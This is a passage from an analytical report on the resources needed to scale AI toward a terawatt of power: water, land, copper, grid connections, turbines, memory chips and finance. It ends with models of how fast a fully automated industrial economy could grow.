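These corrections are part of a wider argument about whether AI's water use deserves attention at all. Masley argues that the amounts are too small for individual users to worry about. He calculates that generating the 0.3 watt-hours for a text prompt uses about 1.4 millilitres of water at the power plant, so a person worried about water would do better to look at almost any other use. The opposing argument is that data centres can strain local supplies at particular times, even if the national average is low. In Newton County, Georgia, a data centre asked for 23 million litres a day, enough to use up the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the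 water," said a representative of the water authority. The two positions are compatible. On this evidence, individual users have little reason to avoid chatbots to save water, but towns have good reason to ask for a developer's peak demand before approving a site.

### Buildings, mines and power plants

Data centre sites take up little land for the power they use. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana covers 9.1 km², including roads, substations and empty ground, and should eventually draw at least 2 GW. That is at most 4.6 km² per gigawatt. At that density, sites for 1 TW of AI would cover 4,600 km², about twice the area of Luxembourg.

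Mines take more land, but not a great deal. Victor Maus and colleagues mapped the world's mines from satellite images in *An update on global mining land use* (2022) and found that they cover about 100,000 km², including waste heaps and ponds. Building 1 TW of AI and its power supply over 20 years would take about 15% of today's copper output each year. Even 15% of the area of all mines, which is far more than this copper would need, is only 15,000 km².

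The land for electricity depends on power density, the average power obtained per square metre of land. John van Zalk and Paul Behrens reviewed published values for the United States in *The spatial extent of renewable and non-renewable power generation* (2018):

| Source | Median power density | Land for 1 GW of continuous supply |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 482 W/m² | 2 km² |
| Nuclear | 241 W/m² | 4 km² |
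| Solar | 6.6 W/m² | 150 km² |
| Wind | 1.8 W/m² | 540 km² |

These values depend on which land is counted. *Land-use intensity of electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape* (Lovering and colleagues, 2022) gives nuclear power the equivalent of about 1,600 W/m², nearly seven times the value in the table. Wind farms look worst in the table because their area includes all the land between turbines, most of which farmers can still use.

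Solar's figure is low partly because a sunny site receives only about 200 W/m² averaged over day, night and seasons, and panels turn roughly a fifth of that into electricity, or about 40 W/m². Developers also leave wide gaps between rows so that panels don't shade each other, which lowers the output per square metre of land. Newer solar farms produce more per square metre than the median. Mark and Greta Bolinger measured American plants in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (2022), and their results convert to 11 to 13 W/m² for the area the panels occupy. Including land for roads and batteries, 10 W/m² is a reasonable round number.

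Power sources that need little land often need more water. A nuclear plant with cooling towers consumes about 2.5 litres of water per kWh and an efficient gas plant about 0.8, while solar and wind farms consume almost none. Hydropower and crops grown for fuel can need a lot of both land and water. Aczel and colleagues estimate that replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72% on average, but takes more than 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land.

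### Solar land at the four reference sizes

At 10 W/m², each gigawatt takes 100 km². World cropland covers about 16 million km², according to the FAO.

| AI power | Solar area | Share of world land | Compared with cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 TW | 10,000 km² | 0.008% | 0.06% |
| 1 TW | 100,000 km² | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 10 TW | 1 million km² | 0.8% | 6% |
| 100 TW | 10 million km² | 8% | 63% |

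The older median of 6.6 W/m² would make every area about 50% larger.

Running 1 TW of AI on solar power would take an area about the size of South Korea, which is also about the area of all the world's mines, so land is unlikely to limit AI at that scale. Ten terawatts would take an area the size of Egypt. At 100 TW, the solar farms would cover an area larger than the Sahara, though still far less than all the world's land. Most of them could go on desert, where they would displace few crops, but the electricity would then have to be sent long distances or the data centres built far from today's cities. If developers chose farmland instead because it is flat and close to power lines, AI would compete with food production well before 100 TW.

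### Checking the estimate of 14,500 square kilometres

Aczel and colleagues give 14,500 km² as the land footprint of the electricity that data centres of all kinds will use in 2030. Very little of that land would have a data centre on it, and less than half of the electricity would be for AI. But news coverage in June 2026 used the figure to warn that AI would soon need more than 14,000 km² of land, and the Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* described this as land for AI data centres.

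The UN's press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), added to the confusion by attributing the whole footprint to "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence". An expert quoted by the Australian centre objected that video streaming, online banking and other services were using data centres long before the AI boom. Aczel and colleagues give separate figures for AI, assuming it will account for 40% of data centres' electricity in 2030, or 378 TWh, with a land footprint of 5,744 km².

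The total itself, 14,500 km², is plausible. It rests on the IEA's 2025 projection of 945 TWh, an average of 108 GW. Spread over that area, this is 7.4 W/m², close to the values for solar power. Solar farms supplying all of it would cover 10,800 km² at 10 W/m² and 16,300 km² at the older median.

This agreement is partly a coincidence, because Aczel and colleagues did not assume solar power. They multiplied electricity use by a world average of about 150 square centimetres per kWh, which blends compact gas and nuclear plants with reservoirs and energy crops that take up far more land. At van Zalk and Behrens's medians, the same electricity would need about 220 km² if it all came from gas plants and 59,000 km² if it all came from wind farms.

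A world average also fits data centres poorly. Aczel and colleagues find that electricity in the United States, which has more data centres than any other country, takes only a fraction of the average amount of land, while British electricity takes more than four times the average. Their total is therefore probably too high for today's power plants. But their figure for AI may be too low, because the IEA now expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030. At the same average, that electricity would take up 7,100 km², about 0.005% of the world's land.

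## What slows construction in the next decade

Over the next decade, builders are more likely to be held back by the speed of manufacturing, permitting and financing than by a shortage of land or copper. Factories can make only so many turbines and memory chips a year, grid operators take time to approve connections, and investors take time to put up money. More spending can speed these up, but only after a delay. Money can't add land to the Earth or copper to its crust, but the amounts needed for 1 TW of AI don't look impossible to obtain. Running it on solar power would take an area the size of South Korea, and building it would take almost three years of the world's copper output.

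### The arithmetic of delay

If demand grows continuously at a rate *g* and new capacity takes *L* years to arrive, then

demand when today's order is ready = present demand × e^(gL)

Existing capacity and orders together must cover demand at the time new construction is finished, or there will be a shortage. Data centres' 17% growth in 2025 corresponds to a continuous growth rate of *g* = ln 1.17 = 0.157. If that rate continues, demand would grow by a factor of e^(0.157 × 2), or 1.4, during construction of a data centre that takes two years to build. For a transmission line that takes seven years, the factor would be e^(0.157 × 7), or 3.0.

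| What the builder orders | Typical wait | Growth of 17% a year | Growth of 25% a year | Growth of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre or chip factory | 2 years | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Large transformer | 3 years | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Gas turbine | 5 years | 2.2 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Transmission line | 7 years | 3.0 | 4.8 | 17 |

The 25% column matches the IEA's forecast for AI-focused data centres to 2030, and the 50% column matches their growth in 2025.

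Long waits also make forecasting errors more expensive. If demand grows 17% a year instead of the forecast 25%, a project that takes two years to build will be 14% too large when it is finished. A transmission line that takes seven years will be 59% too large, and its owner has to recover the cost over several decades. Utilities therefore have good reason to doubt forecasts that data centre developers will readily act on.

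### Grid connections and transformers

A new data centre needs nearby lines and substations to have spare capacity at times of peak demand. Engineers must also study how its load will affect the grid. The IEA finds that getting a connection can take five to ten years in many places, while building a data centre takes one or two. New power plants have to wait for the same engineers. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including generators, batteries and large users, are waiting for connections worldwide, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Yearly spending on grids, now about $400 billion, would have to rise 50% by 2030 to keep up with demand.

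Buyers wait two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Manufacturers are short of a special magnetic steel and of skilled workers. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, which is about 11% a year.

The cheapest remedy is to remove speculative projects from the queue. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that an Ohio utility's new tariff for large users cut its queue from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. There is better evidence for requiring financial commitments, as this tariff does, than for requiring only that a project look mature, but most reforms are too recent for anyone to know whether they shorten the wait.

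Another remedy is a flexible connection, under which the data centre cuts its demand when the grid is short of power. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take 76 GW of new load if its owners cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours. Grids have this spare capacity because utilities build them to meet demand in a few peak hours. Data centres can use it without new transmission lines, but they must be able to pause work or run on batteries.

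### Gas turbines and on-site power

Developers who cannot wait for the grid mostly turn to gas. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the total, which implies world orders of roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year. Few foundries can cast the blades, which spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal.

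Data centres are only part of the cause. About 10% of the American orders were for turbines to power data centres directly, and another 24 GW came from states where data centres use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Even if data centres caused all of those orders, they would account for less than a quarter of the world total.

Manufacturers' backlogs are consistent with the long waits. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that the company was taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031. Its 116 GW backlog would take almost five years to fill at the 24 GW a year it plans to reach by 2028. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW in August and lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

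Both companies are expanding mostly within existing factories because years of weak orders have made the industry cautious. Siemens Energy plans to grow from 17 GW of turbines a year in 2024 to 30 GW by the end of the decade. The shortage has also attracted other suppliers. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo is returning to the U.S. market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), and the aircraft developer Boom Supersonic plans to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028. In November, Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* pointed to some slowing in demand, but Siemens Energy said high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

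Developers have plans for over 100 GW of gas plants on data centre sites, nearly all in the United States. In February 2026, satellite images of 50 GW of these projects showed no construction on 75% of the capacity. Only 5% was complete, the same as a year earlier. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, which would serve 9 to 20 GW of demand.

On-site gas plants need backup turbines because data center operators want power at least 99.999% of the time, but a gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. Suppose a 1 GW site has ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently. All ten are available at once only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 15 turbines, at least ten are available 99.995% of the time, which leaves a shortfall for about 28 minutes a year. If each turbine is available only 85% of the time, the site needs 20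 of them to do as well. The IEA calculates that on-site plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the load they serve. Extra turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so some sites also need stored fuel.

Turbines also respond too slowly to follow changes in AI's power demand. In one case the IEA describes, the power drawn by a block of training servers rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output. Batteries can make up the difference, but China has about 99% of the world's manufacturing capacity for the type usually used.

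On-site power is expensive. The IEA estimates that it costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States with turbines at 85% availability, while large grid users in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60. The difference is about $1,200 a year for each kilowatt of load. But a kilowatt of cutting-edge AI data centre capacity costs about $45,000, or $9,000 a year spread over five years, so getting power one year sooner can be worth more than seven years of the extra electricity cost.

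That calculation only works if the turbines arrive before the grid connection, and with five-year waits they may not. Small turbines and engines are often easier to get. A site in Tennessee used more than 400 MW of gas turbines temporarily, then scaled them down when it got a 150 MW grid connection. BloombergNEF warns that other owners may keep running their gas plants after connecting to the grid, because the plants will already be paid for.

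Small nuclear reactors won't supply much power to data centres this decade. At the start of 2026, operators had agreements or plans for 45 GW of them, but the first aren't due until around 2030.

### Advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory

In 2025, the main limit on AI chip production was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, but by early 2026 it was the supply of memory. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes per processor unit in 2023, and the IEA expects more than 1,000 in 2027.

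Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. In November 2026, headlines on the Chinese financial site JRJ said that chip foundries were raising prices again and that circuit boards could stay scarce into 2027.

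Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which moves part of the shortage to phones and computers. AI developers can store a model's numbers with fewer digits so the model fits in less memory. Neither remedy protects the supply chain from shocks. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, until the war in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026.

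### Permits and finance

Data centres need planning permission, and those with their own gas plants also need air pollution permits. Limited staff time at permitting agencies and local opposition can both hold up approval. If opponents kept blocking or delaying American data centres at the pace of the second quarter of 2025, they would affect about $390 billion of projects a year, half of what the IEA expects the world to invest in data centres annually. But delayed projects may still go ahead, and developers can try another town.

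Developers can also try another country. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 MW, while neighbouring Malaysia has become one of the region's main areas of growth. Some governments instead try to speed up construction by setting up special zones with faster permits near spare grid capacity.

Finance depends on what investors expect AI to earn. Leading cloud companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, almost all the cash their businesses will generate, so they are borrowing more. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors have become more cautious, and by February 2026 the newer companies that rent out AI computing had lost almost all their stock market gains since the previous March. But major model providers reported that their revenue had grown fivefold in a year. In China, where senior officials have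 warned against overinvestment, companies have cancelled many projects.

At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, 1 TW of data centres would cost $40 to $50 trillion. Over ten years, that is $4 to $5 trillion a year, which is six or seven times what the cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 and about 4% of the world's economic output. Governments and companies have financed projects of similar size relative to the economy before, but only when revenue or a war justified the spending. Mass production would probably lower the cost, but owners would have to replace the chips every few years.

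### Checking a 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. They considered four constraints:

| Constraint | Forecast for 2030 | Operations it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
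| Chips | 20 to 400 million equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the delay as data moves through the chips | None given | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 report from Epoch AI, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was feasible by 2030 and that power was the tightest constraint. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4 needed, which would require growth of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is consistent with that growth rate.

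The power forecast looks sound so far, though its lower end may prove too low. Companies are already building campuses of 1 GW or more, and JRJ reports that the IEA used satellite images of 93 AI-only sites to find that data centre capacity grew tenfold in two years.

Sevilla and colleagues correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in chip production. Their range also looks reachable. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so 25 GW of servers would hold 19 million H100s. The best chips are now three times as efficient, and 25 GW of servers using them would be equivalent to nearly 60 million H100s. One year of memory-limited production could therefore exceed the bottom of the range. But their ranking of power as a tighter constraint than chips did not hold in early 2026, when memory limited how many AI servers manufacturers could make.

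Limited data has not stopped progress, partly because developers now train models heavily on the models' own scored attempts at problems, so progress depends less on the amount of human writing available. The latency forecast remains untested because Grok 4's training run was thousands of times too small to reach that limit. Sevilla and colleagues gave no separate limits for permits or finance, but they noted that such a run would require hundreds of billions of dollars.

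### Record build rates and the first terawatt

AI-focused data centres averaged about 17 GW in 2025. The fastest expansions of electricity supply give some idea of how long the rest of the first terawatt could take:

| Yardstick | Average power added per year | Time to add 1 TW |
|---|---|---|
| China's electricity generation, 2021 | 86 GW | 12 years |
| World solar installation, 2024 | 70 to 90 GW | 11 to 14 years |
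| Forecast growth in world electricity demand, 2026 | 118 GW | 8 to 9 years |
| All the gas turbines that leading manufacturers can make | 45 to 54 GW | 19 to 22 years |

China generated about 750 TWh more in 2021 than in 2020. The solar row assumes that the roughly 600 GW of panels installed in 2024 average 12% to 15% of their peak output. The demand row applies the 3.6% growth forecast in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) to the agency's total for 2025. The turbine row assumes that turbines run 90% of the time.

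These times assume that AI gets all the new electricity. If it got half of the growth in world demand, reaching 1 TW would take about 17 years, until the early 2040s. For comparison, China's yearly electricity generation rose from about 1,360 TWh in 2000 to 10,090 TWh in 2024, an increase of almost exactly 1 TW in 24 years.

If AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, they would reach 1 TW around 2035. In the final year they would add more than 330 GW, nearly three times the growth in electricity demand that the IEA forecasts for the whole world in 2026. No country has built power plants that fast. Solar manufacturers come closest to having the capacity, since their factories can make about twice as many panels as people install. However, BloombergNEF finds that solar and wind have supplied very little of data centres' on-site power, because they take more land than gas plants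 and cannot produce power on demand.

Chip production would also have to grow 11-fold to sustain AI's use of 1 TW. With the server life, load and overhead assumed earlier for 2030, shipping 25 GW of new servers a year can sustain a fleet that uses only 90 GW. Sustaining 1 TW would take about 280 GW of new servers a year. If the power needed to run each year's chips kept growing 1.8-fold a year, manufacturers could close that gap in roughly four years once the memory shortage ends. Electricity supply has never grown nearly that fast, so power will probably determine when AI reaches 1 TW.

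## How fast an automated industrial economy could grow

Today, building another factory is worthwhile only if there are workers to run it. If AI and robots could do all the work of mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation, factories could produce their own workforce. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines, factories and power plants could make more of themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that such an economy could double in about a year using 2017 production methods. By comparison, the world's electricity demand would take 23 years to double at its 2025 growth rate of 3%.

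### An economy with one industry

Imagine an economy with a single industry, whose product serves as both its raw material and its equipment. Making one unit uses up *a* units, which leaves 1 − *a*. Producing one unit a year takes *k* units of equipment, and a fraction *d* of the equipment wears out each year. If robots do all the work and nobody consumes anything, everything left over becomes new equipment. Each unit of equipment produces 1/*k* units a year, so the stock of equipment grows at the rate

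g = (1 − a)/k − d

With the illustrative values *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.07, growth is 0.5/0.8 − 0.07 = 0.555 a year. This is a continuous rate, so the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.555 = 1.25 years. If equipment cost twice as much (*k* = 1.6), growth would fall to 0.24 a year and the doubling time would rise to 2.9 years.

Consumption slows growth even more. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If they consumed four-fifths of what was left over in the one-industry economy, growth would be 0.2 × 0.625 − 0.07 = 0.055 a year, a tenth of the maximum. People today have little reason to save much more, because most of the extra machines would stand idle for lack of workers, but automation would remove that obstacle.

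### Many industries at once

Real industries depend on each other, so none can outgrow its suppliers for long. Suppose that making one unit of machines a year requires one unit of machines in factories and 0.2 units of electricity a year, and that generating one unit of electricity a year requires four units of machines in power plants. The economy then needs 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 units of machines for each unit it makes a year. If machines again wear out at 7% a year, the economy grows by 1/1.8 − 0.07 = 0.49, or 49% a year. If power plants needed twice as many machines to generate the same electricity, growth would fall to 31% a year, even though the factories would be as productive as before.

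In this example, the economy can sustain its maximum growth rate only if power plants make up 44% of its equipment. An economy that starts with too few power plants has to build more before it can grow that fast.

The same calculation for hundreds of industries uses Leontief's input-output tables. With outputs *x* and purchased inputs *A* as before, let *B* hold the equipment that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and *D* the equipment that wears out. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate, then

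x = Ax + Dx + gBx

With one industry, *A* is *a*, *B* is *k* and *D* is *dk*, which gives the earlier formula. With many industries, the fastest growth rate they can all sustain together, *g*, requires one particular mix of industries. 1/*g* is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate for an economy that reinvests everything.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

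Binder applied this method to American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. He took the value of each industry's buildings and equipment, and the rate at which they wear out, from government statistics. He added $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities to about $27 trillion of private capital. He then used surveys of spare capacity to work out how much more the same equipment could produce if it ran longer.

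The table shows his annual growth rates as he adds each correction. "Emergency" means running plants around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and the last column assumes no stops.

| Corrections included | Current hours | Full capacity, current shifts | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
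| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. It would double in 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption, or 1.2 to 2.2 years after.

At the prices Binder assumes, robots and computing have little effect on growth. A $30,000 robot that works almost all the time does the work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. That estimate is based on the assumption that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. In his later article, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing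 would not affect growth significantly. But in his results, that increase cuts the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

The correction for mining and fuel is probably too small for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. It doubles the equipment that mines and wells need, to allow for poorer ores and some replacement of fuels. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a complete switch at projected 2030 costs, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of batteries. These figures don't include construction lags. Four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night, so a real solar economy would need even more equipment.

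Lags slow growth because equipment on order produces nothing while the rest of the economy expands. If new equipment takes *L* years to enter service, an economy growing at rate *g* needs about e^(gL) times as much capital for the same output. Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, far shorter than today's waits of two to three years for a transformer and up to five for a gas turbine. He replies that most of the wait is time spent in a queue, and that a factory can make a large transformer in about three months. That is a fair answer if transformer factories have grown along with the rest of the economy. But if buildings took an average of two years to become useful, the 0.79 rate would fall below 0.5.

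For consumption, Binder uses a standard economic rule for how much a society should save:

g = (r − ρ)/η

*r* is the maximum growth rate, ρ is how much less people value consumption for each year they wait, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, a maximum growth rate of 0.59 falls to about 0.33. Nobody knows how people would save in such an economy, so this is the least certain row in the table.

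If the economy grew at its maximum rate, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%, while data centres would account for only 0.5%. Most of the steel, concrete and electricity would therefore go into factories that make other factories, and counting only data centres would miss most of the growth in AI's demand for these resources.

Binder also ran the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data. The free-labour rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable. The result is therefore not limited to American industry. But all these figures assume free labour, so their agreement is not evidence that full automation will happen.

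### Starting from today's economy

No existing economy has the mix of industries that would grow fastest. The United States, for example, makes plenty of consumer goods and services but relatively few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift toward a faster-growing mix using 71 sectors. A computer program sets the investment in each sector while keeping people's consumption of every product at or above today's level.

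Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. Binder treats them as the best single measure of its overall size. With plants running around the clock and no construction lags, utilities double in 2.4 years. More realistic assumptions lengthen that:

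| Maximum share of output invested | Construction lag | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

The time the economy takes to double depends only weakly on the initial investment. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into automated industry. If they put in only 0.1%, it still takes only about twelve years, because a small automated sector that keeps doubling soon catches up.

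Doubling electricity generation in 4.3 years requires a continuous growth rate of about 16% a year. China's generation grew at about half that rate between 2000 and 2024, so the first doubling would be about twice as fast as any large economy has achieved. Later doublings would exceed that record by much more. At a continuous rate of 59% a year, growth would be seven times as fast as China's.

Supplying 10 TW of AI and its supply chain with new electricity would require world generation to grow 3.8-fold, which would take under seven years if the whole world could match the growth in the first row of the table. Supplying 100 TW would require 29-fold growth, or almost five doublings. This would take about 11 years if the later doublings took 20 months each, Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. Both times are counted from when robots can do all industrial work everywhere,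 and neither accounts for limits on the planet's supply of energy and materials.

### Faster production methods

Today's factories use methods that make sense when workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. In an automated economy that doubled every year, labour would be cheap and capital very expensive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster growth could be if producers switched to current or past methods that suit those conditions better.

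Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises the growth rate from 0.68, his baseline with more detailed lags, to 0.88. He also considers three changes with less evidence behind them:

- Average plants could catch up with good ones. Those at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more than average from the same inputs, but only about a third of the spread reflects things AI could improve, such as management.
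- Builders could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy will be a billion times larger by the time it fails.
- Factories could use more robot labour and less specialised machinery.

Together with removing human overhead, these raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41. The figures for cheaper equipment are poorly supported, because the AI model Claude estimated the upper limits on how far each type could change without using measurements.

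Older production methods might raise growth even more. The maximum growth rate the American economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed per unit of output. With robots to do the work, a 1947 steel mill could be a better investment than a modern one. Binder lets his model choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the 97 products he can compare across years. Using only the most comparable products and removing human overhead, he gets a maximum growth rate of 1.12. With all 97 products, better management and shorter-lived equipment, he gets 1.69 to 1.84.

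His central range is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The lower end is much better supported than the upper. Lags also limit what better methods can achieve. If equipment would grow at a rate *r* without delays, a delay of *L* years lowers growth to the solution of

g = r × e^(−gL)

With a one-year delay, increasing *r* from 1 to 10 only raises *g* from 0.57 to 1.75. To grow much faster than that, an economy has to build faster as well as more cheaply.

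### Whether doubling could take weeks

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note, goes further and describes three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them through phones and sensors. The note estimates a one-time gain of about tenfold, from workers who are twice as productive, firms that are three times better run, and twice as many people in manual jobs. This looks too high, because tenfold output would also require far more materials and equipment, and Binder's figures for plants suggest that AI management could close only a small part of the gap between average and excellent firms.

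In the second stage, robots replace human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half its physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten to one because factories could run day and night and be better managed. The other method compares a robot's cost of about $100,000 with the $240,000 of work it could do in a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but they lengthen the estimate because new robots would also need new factories. These rough calculations broadly agree with Binder's, although they don't model the mines and power plants that supply the factories.

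Growth then accelerates as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after total production has doubled a certain number of times. Based on such data, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. If nothing slowed growth, the doubling time would shrink towards zero within six years.

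Something would intervene, because each improvement in speed requires many more robots. Cutting the doubling time from a year to a week is a 52-fold gain. If growth doubles after every *n* doublings of the robot population, the population has to grow 52ⁿ-fold first:

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Growth in robots before they double weekly | Power for the robots, starting from 10 million at 1 kW each |
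|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 0.5 TW |
| 3 | 140,000-fold | 1,400 TW |
| 5 | 380 million-fold | 3.8 million TW |

The last figure is about 30 times all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from a rough calculation that the number of robots would be doubling in less than a day before the planet ran out of room for them. Reaching that rate would require either very fast learning or robots that become much smaller and use much less power.

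Their third stage is nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things from the atomic scale up. As evidence that fast copying is possible, they point out that bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. But a fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, whereas an industrial economy has to start from rock, air and sunlight. Still, smaller machines would probably reproduce faster. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most of its processes would run five times faster. Doubling in weeks would also require technology that nobody has built and power supplies that quickly generate as much energy as was used to make them.

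### From possible growth to likely growth

A maximum growth rate is the fastest that equipment could multiply, but its owners may choose much slower growth. Vasco Grilo made this objection when he reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, arguing that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed the arguments and came to a similar conclusion. It defines explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a year, and finds this plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. But it warns against high confidence, because the prediction relies on models far outside the conditions in which they are known to work.

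Full automation is the assumption that matters most. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks with weak links. Even when machines do most tasks and improve rapidly, the tasks that still need people hold back total output. Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If the remaining tasks took a twentieth of today's labour and the freed workers could learn them, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. A 20-fold increase in the world's electricity would be about 72 TW, so needing people for a twentieth of the work would not prevent growth to 10 TW. If a quarter of the work still needed people, growth would stall after two doublings.

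Industry averages can also hide a bottleneck. Data centres are a small part of Binder's growing economy, so fixing a shortage of ordinary chips would take fairly few resources. But the most advanced chips depend on a few companies with unusually complicated equipment, and a table that treats all semiconductors as one product cannot show how fast those companies could expand.

The tables also record dollars at 2017 prices. Prices would change completely in an automated economy, but a price change alone doesn't alter the calculated growth rate. If the price of steel doubled for every buyer, the table would show twice as many dollars of steel going into each car, and half as much of every other input going into each dollar of steel, and the two changes would cancel. A more serious problem is that the physical inputs needed to make each product might change. Machinery would have to expand 16-fold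 as a share of output, and the next machine factory might be less productive than the average existing one. In 1945 Leontief projected American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. That is encouraging, but the economy changed far less in those five years than it would in a 16-fold shift toward machinery.

Weak demand could limit this growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary human wants could support at least three doublings in output. Growth beyond that would need other buyers, such as armies or owners who want more computing for its own sake. He also expects countries and companies that consume instead of reinvesting to fall behind their competitors. Investors who doubted that demand would last might stop funding new construction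 long before ordinary wants were met.

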